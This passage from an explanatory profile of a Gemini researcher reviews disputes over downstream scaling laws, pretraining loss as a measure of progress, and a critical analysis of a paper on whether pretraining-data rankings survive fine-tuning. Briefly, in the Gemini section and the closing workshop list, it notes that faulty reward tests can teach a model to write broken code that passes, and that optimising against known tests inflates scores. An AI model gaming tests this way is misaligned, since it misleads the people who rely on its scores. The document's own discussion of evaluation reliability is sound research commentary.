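In an appendix, the researchers tested the same law on SuperGLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, after pretraining on English text. They report that it describes the scores for question answering, reasoning, reading comprehension and textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They also plotted results for CommitmentBank and Words in Context, but didn't list them among the tasks it describes. They give no prediction errors for any of these tasks, so this is only modest evidence that the law extends beyond translation. The formula also has no upper limit, which doesn't matter for BLEU scores well below 100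 but becomes a problem when accuracy approaches 100%.

### The dispute over downstream scaling laws

Other researchers have since disagreed about whether task scores can be predicted reliably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, were noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

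Lourie and colleagues didn't test Isik's law directly, because they tried to predict scores from the loss, while she predicts them from the amount of pretraining data. But their results support her warning about loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, models pretrained on the web dataset RedPajama looked better than models pretrained on C4, another web dataset, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on program code.

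They also found that scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean law in another's, even though both groups pretrained on the same dataset. The groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. This finding is more awkward for Isik, because a law that works in one laboratory may fail in another for reasons that have nothing to do with the data. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) reports a similar problem in translation. Laws fitted on one dataset didn't match the results on another, and smaller models gave a poor estimate for one with 6.9 billion parameters.

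In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Koyejo and colleagues traced an additional difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a wrong one from 1% to 5%. It is better at predicting the correct text but now gets the question wrong. For about 90% of the questions in a school science test set, the probability of the correct answer was closely correlated with training compute. After the researchers compared that probability with those of the other choices, the correlation was close for only 40%. This can't explain the French results, because BLEU doesn't involve a choice between fixed answers, but it is another way for a score to stall while the loss improves.

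Some newer methods predict well, and they tend to avoid relying on average loss:

- Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from training compute. Their formula has a ceiling of 100%. Across twelve benchmarks, it missed by about 2 points on average for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for fitting. The worst miss, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. Going through an intermediate measure such as loss did worse, because the errors of the two steps add up.
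- Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a paper that shares three authors with *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, trained a small neural network to make the predictions. It reads the early scores of a training run and the model's probability for each token in a test text. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard law based on average loss.
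- Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, predicted BLEU from training compute and the length of the prompt. The average error was 0.7 BLEU points on the Llama 2 models used for fitting, but between 1.7 and 5.9 points on five others. These models translated from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues also compared a network that used only past task scores with one that used average probabilities on the test text as well. The first was more accurate on eight of the ten tasks for which they give separate figures. This is good evidence for Isik's decision to extrapolate task scores directly, though it doesn't show that her particular formula is the right one.

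### Loss as a measure of progress in 2026

Isik's models were small and are old by 2026 standards, and companies still follow loss closely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should use cross-entropy loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, as a shared measure of progress. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

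The French result doesn't contradict this use of loss, because Pachocki compares whole generations of models, whose abilities differ enormously, while Isik compared checkpoints of one small model on one task. Her result is a reason not to use loss to choose the data for a particular task.

The main objection in 2026 is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage that trains the model further by rewarding good results. Kaplan (2026) made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while agreeing that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, had linked BLEU to loss in 2021. The effect of reinforcement learning can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and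 149 on an index of capabilities.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged this weakness. He also conceded that loss is hard to compare between companies, that it has little connection to evaluations people can act on, and that nobody knows its lowest possible value, the *E* in Isik's formula. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress loss misses in models whose weights are public. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

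## Evaluation across training stages and her work on Gemini

### Her work on Gemini

Isik's work on Gemini's pretraining covered both predicting performance and the quality of the evaluations. She now runs evaluation and measurement for training Gemini to code by reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results. For code, the reward can come from running the program against a set of tests. Flaws in this scoring do more harm than flaws in an ordinary benchmark, because if the tests pass broken programs, the model will learn to write them.

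She also writes that she joined Gemini's "code strike team," now the mid-training team, in its early days. Mid-training comes between pretraining and fine-tuning and usually uses a smaller amount of carefully chosen data. An older Google Research profile lists both Gemini data and Gemini evaluations among her subjects.

Isik lists herself as a core contributor to three generations of Gemini, but the Gemini 2.5 report appears under the whole team's name. Reports of this kind don't show what she did, so there is no basis for crediting her with any particular Gemini result. Her published work on evaluation uses far smaller models.

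### Does the best data stay the best?

Developers often choose pretraining data by training small models on several mixtures, testing them straight after pretraining and picking the mixture that scores best. Users, however, get a model that has also been fine-tuned. If the early scores predict the scores after fine-tuning, developers can skip fine-tuning every candidate, which was the slow part of the procedure in Isik's translation paper. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested whether the early scores are predictive in *The Magic Correlations*. Isik is the last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher on the project.

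The researchers trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, program code and reference material such as Wikipedia. The web text came from one of three datasets: RefinedWeb, which has had little quality filtering; FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages; or DCLM, which keeps pages that a model rated as good. For each dataset, they made three mixtures, with 65%, 45% and 25% web text. Code and reference material made up the rest.

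They report pretraining the small model on 12 billion tokens and the large one on 52 billion. The batch size and number of steps in their appendix imply about 210 billion for both, and they don't explain the difference.

They then fine-tuned every model on Tulu-v2-mix, a public collection of instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested the models on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks in four groups: commonsense, science, natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another) and semantic understanding (for example, judging whether two questions mean the same thing). The model's answer is the choice it gives the highest probability. Its confidence is that probability, averaged over the benchmark.

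For each benchmark they calculated a cross-stage correlation:

$$r=\operatorname{corr}\bigl(\mathbf a^{\text{before}},\,\mathbf a^{\text{after}}\bigr)$$

Each **a** is a list of nine accuracies, one per mixture, measured before or after fine-tuning. If *r* is 1, the nine points lie on a rising straight line, so the late scores can be predicted perfectly from the early ones. If *r* is 0, there is no linear relationship, and if *r* is negative, mixtures with higher accuracy before fine-tuning tended to have lower accuracy after it. They calculated the same correlation for confidence.

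According to the paper's table of individual benchmarks, the average accuracy correlation was 0.49 in the small model and 0.59 in the large one. The average confidence correlation fell from 0.66 in the small model to 0.41 in the large one. (The main text has slightly different averages.) Even with a correlation of 0.59, the early differences between mixtures account for only about a third of the variation in the later ones.

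The correlations behind these averages also differed widely between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday event, the correlation was 0.99 at both sizes. On WiC, where a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the correlation was −0.07 for the small model and −0.43 for the large one. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, it was 0.11 and 0.26.

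The table below shows the average correlation within each group. It also compares the large model's accuracy after fine-tuning with the score expected from guessing, based on the number of answer choices.

| Group | Guessing | Large model | Accuracy correlation, small → large | Confidence correlation, small → large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense (7 benchmarks) | 40% | 51–52% | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.40 |
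| Science (4) | 25% | 54–55% | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.82 → 0.49 |
| Language inference (4) | 42% | 43–44% | 0.43 → 0.63 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
| Semantic understanding (5) | 50% | 52–53% | 0.39 → 0.32 | 0.62 → 0.54 |

Fan and colleagues recommend science and commonsense benchmarks for early decisions and advise caution with the other two groups. For language inference, only the small model's results support that caution. In the large model, these benchmarks carried over as well as the science benchmarks did.

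A good score on one benchmark is a weak guide to scores on related benchmarks. Among the commonsense benchmarks, mixtures that helped one often hurt another. Even in science, the most coherent group, the large model's early score on one benchmark had an average correlation of only 0.25 with its later score on a different one. Early HellaSwag scores predict later HellaSwag scores very well, but a developer can't use them as a stand-in for commonsense in general.

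### What nine mixtures can show

With only nine mixtures, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Nine of the 20 accuracy correlations exceed that threshold at each size, and six benchmarks do so at both: HellaSwag, PIQA, COPA, BoolQ, ARC-Easy and CommitmentBank. Chance alone would produce about one in 20, so early scores clearly correlate with later ones on some benchmarks.

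The evidence against particular benchmarks is weaker. MultiRC's correlation of 0.26 in the large model has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the benchmark could be nearly useless or quite a good predictor. Testing more mixtures would narrow this interval considerably. *DataDecide*, a public suite of models for studying how well small experiments pick out the best pretraining data, covers 25 datasets, enough for a correlation of 0.4 to be statistically significant.

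The paper's list of "highly reliable" benchmarks also doesn't match its own numbers. To qualify, a benchmark needs correlations above 0.6 for both accuracy and confidence at both model sizes. The paper lists HellaSwag, PIQA, COPA and QQP, but only HellaSwag and COPA meet this standard. In the large model, PIQA's confidence correlation is 0.18, and neither of QQP's correlations is above 0.6.

The claim that accuracy carries over better in larger models is also weakly supported. From the small model to the large one, the correlation rose on 11 benchmarks, fell on 8 and stayed the same on one. The fall in the confidence correlation is more convincing because it appears on 15 of the 20 benchmarks. But size may not be the cause, since the large model was also fine-tuned for twice as many steps at half the learning rate, according to the appendix.

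Another problem is that the models were barely better than guessing on half of the groups. Fan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reorganises how models handle subtle questions about language. It is at least as likely that these models could hardly do the tasks, in which case their scores may mostly reflect which answer they tend to give. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a report on a competition to design better tests for early training, describes a similar problem. On other common benchmarks, models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters scored close to chance during their first 200 billion tokens of training, and the scores were too noisy to tell the models apart.

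This matters for the paper's most striking result, a reversal between small and large models. Before fine-tuning, small models trained on FineWeb-Edu mixtures scored 5.0 points higher on language inference than those trained on RefinedWeb mixtures, but large models trained on FineWeb-Edu mixtures scored 4.4 points lower. Fan and colleagues conclude that small experiments can lead researchers to choose the wrong data for a larger model.

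That may well be true, but the evidence is thin. One of the four language inference benchmarks, CommitmentBank, has only 56 questions. If the four count equally, ten more right answers on it would raise the group's average by about 4.5 points. The researchers report no repeat runs that would show how much scores vary by chance. The comparison also mixes two changes, because the RefinedWeb mixtures always used code from the StarCoder dataset and the FineWeb-Edu mixtures always used code from The Stack v2.

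Fan and colleagues' table of final scores for the large model shows FineWeb-Edu ahead again after fine-tuning, by 44.1% to 43.2%, although they write that the reversal persists in weaker form. A developer who had dropped FineWeb-Edu because of the 4.4-point deficit would have gained nothing on language inference. The science results are more consistent. FineWeb-Edu led by 2.1 points in the small model and 2.5 in the large one before fine-tuning, and it still led by 0.8 points in the large model afterwards.

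The results on code have a similar weakness. HellaSwag scores fell steeply as the share of code rose, and Fan and colleagues suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical world. But in these mixtures more code always meant less web text and more reference material, so the loss of web text could explain the drop just as well. The wide range of web text, from 25% to 65%, could also help explain HellaSwag's near-perfect correlation, because such different mixtures are easy to rank. Developers often choose between mixtures that are much more alike.

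Fan and colleagues acknowledge most of the broader limits. They used two small model sizes and one fine-tuning dataset, and they didn't test code generation or long documents. They also warn that reinforcement learning from human feedback may give different results. Isik now works on code and reinforcement learning at Gemini, so the paper offers little direct guidance for her job.

### Confidence and calibration

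A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Good calibration helps people decide when to trust an answer.

To measure it, Fan and colleagues correlated the model's average accuracy with its average confidence across the benchmarks in each group. The correlation was about 0.8 for science, close to zero for commonsense, and between −0.06 and −0.37 for semantic understanding. They concluded that in the last two groups the models tend to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

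That doesn't follow, because the calculation compares whole benchmarks and never separates right answers from wrong ones. An invented example shows the problem:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The model is more confident on the benchmark where it is less accurate, so the correlation is negative. Within each benchmark, however, it assigns higher confidence to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones.

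A high correlation doesn't guarantee good calibration either. A model with accuracies of 50% and 60% and confidences of 90% and 100% would have a perfect correlation but be overconfident by 40 points in both cases. The paper's advice that confidence scores are trustworthy for science therefore needs better evidence. The usual check is to group individual answers by confidence and see how often the model is right at each level.

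The correlations also rest on very few points. The science and language inference groups have four benchmarks each, and with four points a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant. In the large model before fine-tuning, the language inference correlation went from −0.32 to −0.64 to 0.26 as the share of code rose from 25% to 35% to 45%, which looks like noise.

The cross-stage confidence correlation has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't involve accuracy. It shows that mixtures that produce confident small models before fine-tuning still tend to do so afterwards, especially on commonsense and science. This doesn't support Fan and colleagues' recommendation to use early confidence to find models that will be well calibrated later, because a model's accuracy can change while its confidence stays the same.

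### Her public position on evaluation

Isik gave a talk called "Beyond Pretraining Loss" five times in 2025. The abstract that Bilkent University published for the February talk is the clearest public statement of her position. In it, she argues that pretraining loss alone doesn't fully capture how pretraining data affects performance on a task, and that predicting the task score directly gives a fuller picture of the data's value. She still describes scaling laws for loss as a source of "valuable insights".

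Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have since taken up the same problem in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They also argue that loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. They add that testing models directly on the tasks is expensive, and they look for other measures to use instead. Cost is also a difficulty for Isik's approach.

Her talks have moved from pretraining data towards evaluation in general. By June 2025, the subtitle of her talk "Beyond Pretraining Loss" had changed from the value of pretraining data to predicting downstream performance. In May 2026 she gave a guest lecture in a Stanford course on AI measurement science, and in July she spoke on "Evaluating Large Language Models: Methods and Challenges" at an AI summer school in Istanbul. This was probably the school described in Bilim Akademisi's *BAYZYO 2026* (2026), which Turkey's Science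 Academy planned for 3–6 July at Piri Reis University. Her site links to no recordings or slides of these talks.

The two evaluation workshops she helped run suggest which problems she considers important, although their aims were not hers alone. She was lead organiser of the one at NeurIPS in December 2025. NeurIPS's *Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle* (2025) lists Rishi Bommasani, Diyi Yang and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, among her co-organisers. The organisers explain on the workshop's page, *LLM eval workshop*, that they wanted evaluation methods that cover a model's whole development, from pretraining to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They were particularly interested in how results at one stage depend on results at another, which is also the subject of *The Magic Correlations*.

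In the LLM-eval workshop's *Call for Papers*, the organisers also invited work on evaluating the potential risks of language models. On her site, in her main papers and in her published talk abstracts, Isik states no view of her own on AI risk, timelines or governance.

The workshop at COLM, a conference on language models, took place in San Francisco on 9 October 2026. Its organisers argued that ordinary benchmarks rest on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that test questions are independent of one another and that models are passive. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* (2026), they set out three problems:

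- An agent that uses tools over many steps changes its own situation as it goes, so its results at different steps aren't independent samples.
- Developers optimise their models against known tests, so a score can rise without any matching gain in ability.
- The world and the uses of a model change after release, so a test can gradually stop measuring what it once did.

They also ran a competition to predict a model's answers from a few observed ones, which could make testing cheaper. Of the three problems, optimisation against known tests is closest to Isik's current job, since reinforcement learning trains a model directly on its scores. Her site lists no paper on how to keep such scores reliable.
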